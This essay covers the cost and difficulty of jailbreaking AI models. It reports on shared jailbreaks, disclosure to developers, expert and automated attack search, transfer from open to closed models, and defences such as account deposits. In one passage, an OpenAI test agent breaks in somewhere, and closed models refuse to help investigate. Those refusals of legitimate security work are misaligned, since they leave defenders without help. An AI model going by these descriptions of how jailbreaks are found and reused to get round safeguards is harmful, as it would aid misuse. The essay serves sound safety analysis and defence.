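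This kind of reuse already happens. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The Cognitive Revolution describes Cambridge research that found that the terrorist group Boko Haram had used language models to help with explosives, and that its cells trained one another in jailbreaking. Such a group needs only one member who can devise a jailbreak, because that person can teach the others.

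Sharing also gives the developer a chance to find the jailbreak and block it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Companies also disagree about what is urgent. Gleave recalls reporting similar universal jailbreaks to two developers. One treated the problem as its highest priority, and the other said it wasn't on its roadmap.

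A common rating could help with this. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes one proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Like Anthropic's draft scale, it accounts for how widely a jailbreak works and how easy it is to use, which largely determine how useful one person's discovery is to others.

### How long experts need

Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). But the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

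At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the cost of the attack rose from $33 to $1,400 in six months. That is a large improvement, but the attack still takes less than a working day.

The 2026 figures come from different tests, so they don't continue the same series. The institute's testers spent a little over two days on the safeguards built for Fable 5 and got some steps of longer cyberattacks, but no universal jailbreak. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-protected models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Three 40-hour weeks at the same invented rate would cost $24,000.

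Protection has improved unevenly. Davies found that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Safeguards also do not improve automatically as models become more capable. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, and Davies attributes the improvement in protection to companies' investment in safeguards.

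### When AI does the attacker's work

Much of the cost of an attack is skilled labour, which AI may make cheaper. Some attackers in the 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues were already language models. In one version, the researchers retrained the attacking model during the attack so that it learned from its successes. That model succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a published defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt.

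People still did much of the thinking. The researchers chose the method they expected to work best against each defence, and contestants beat the automated search on the scenarios both attempted. Nasr and colleagues also describe existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and hard to set up. One well-known method makes 256,000 queries to produce a single 20-token string.

FAR.AI's results give a rough measure of how much human judgement helped attackers in 2026. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Using the same building blocks, the expert therefore succeeded about 12 times as often as random selection against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini. Neither method found anything against the two stronger products. A capable AI system might learn to choose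 almost as well as the expert, but FAR.AI compared the expert only with random selection.

In other 2026 tests, automated attackers beat some defences but rarely got past CaMeL or Fable 5's safeguards. The search that beat Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers ran automatically, but people had to invent it, and a specialist needed weeks just to reproduce it.

If AI systems learn to build such searches, a small computing bill could replace the weeks of engineering. A guest in CyberScoop's September 2026 interview *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described training AI attackers by trial and error and finding jailbreaks on small open models that worked directly on leading commercial systems. But Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that machine-made strings developed on open models now transfer less well because companies' training methods have diverged. Both accounts could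 be true if persuasive wording transfers better than gibberish.

Developers can use automated attackers too. OpenAI has AI systems attack its models as part of training them to refuse, so cheaper attacks also make this training cheaper. But an operator has to find and fix weaknesses before somebody exploits them, and old versions of a model can stay in use for months.

AI can't remove every cost in the same way. An attacker who keeps losing accounts has to replace them, however good the search program is. Gleave considers bans currently weak because resellers sell new accounts cheaply, and he suggests that companies require a minimum deposit. In the earlier invented example, a search used up 3,300 accounts. If each required a $100 deposit, the attacker would spend $330,000 on accounts, a thousand times as much as on queries. Honest customers would lose nothing, since they could spend the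 deposit on ordinary use.

Gleave doubted for a decade that anybody could solve the problem, but he now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs long, detailed help. The model has to understand the harmful task and keep working on it for thousands of words without any monitor noticing, whereas an attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier makes one mistake. Gleave is less optimistic about cybersecurity, where harmful and legitimate requests can look almost the same and very strict filters also obstruct defenders. He says OpenAI had to use an openly available model to investigate a break-in by one of its own test agents because the closed ones refused to help.

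In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued that AI developers need to slow down enough to build the technology safely (Amodei, 2026). Amodei also revealed a delay in the company's training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A slower pace could give developers more time to strengthen their filters, and they are likely to need that time. Fable 5 withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks in July, but a more capable model is more useful to an attacker who succeeds. People who wouldn't spend $14,000 on help with a few steps of a cyberattack might spend it on a model that could carry out the whole operation, so a developer has to keep making jailbreaks more expensive to deter the same people.
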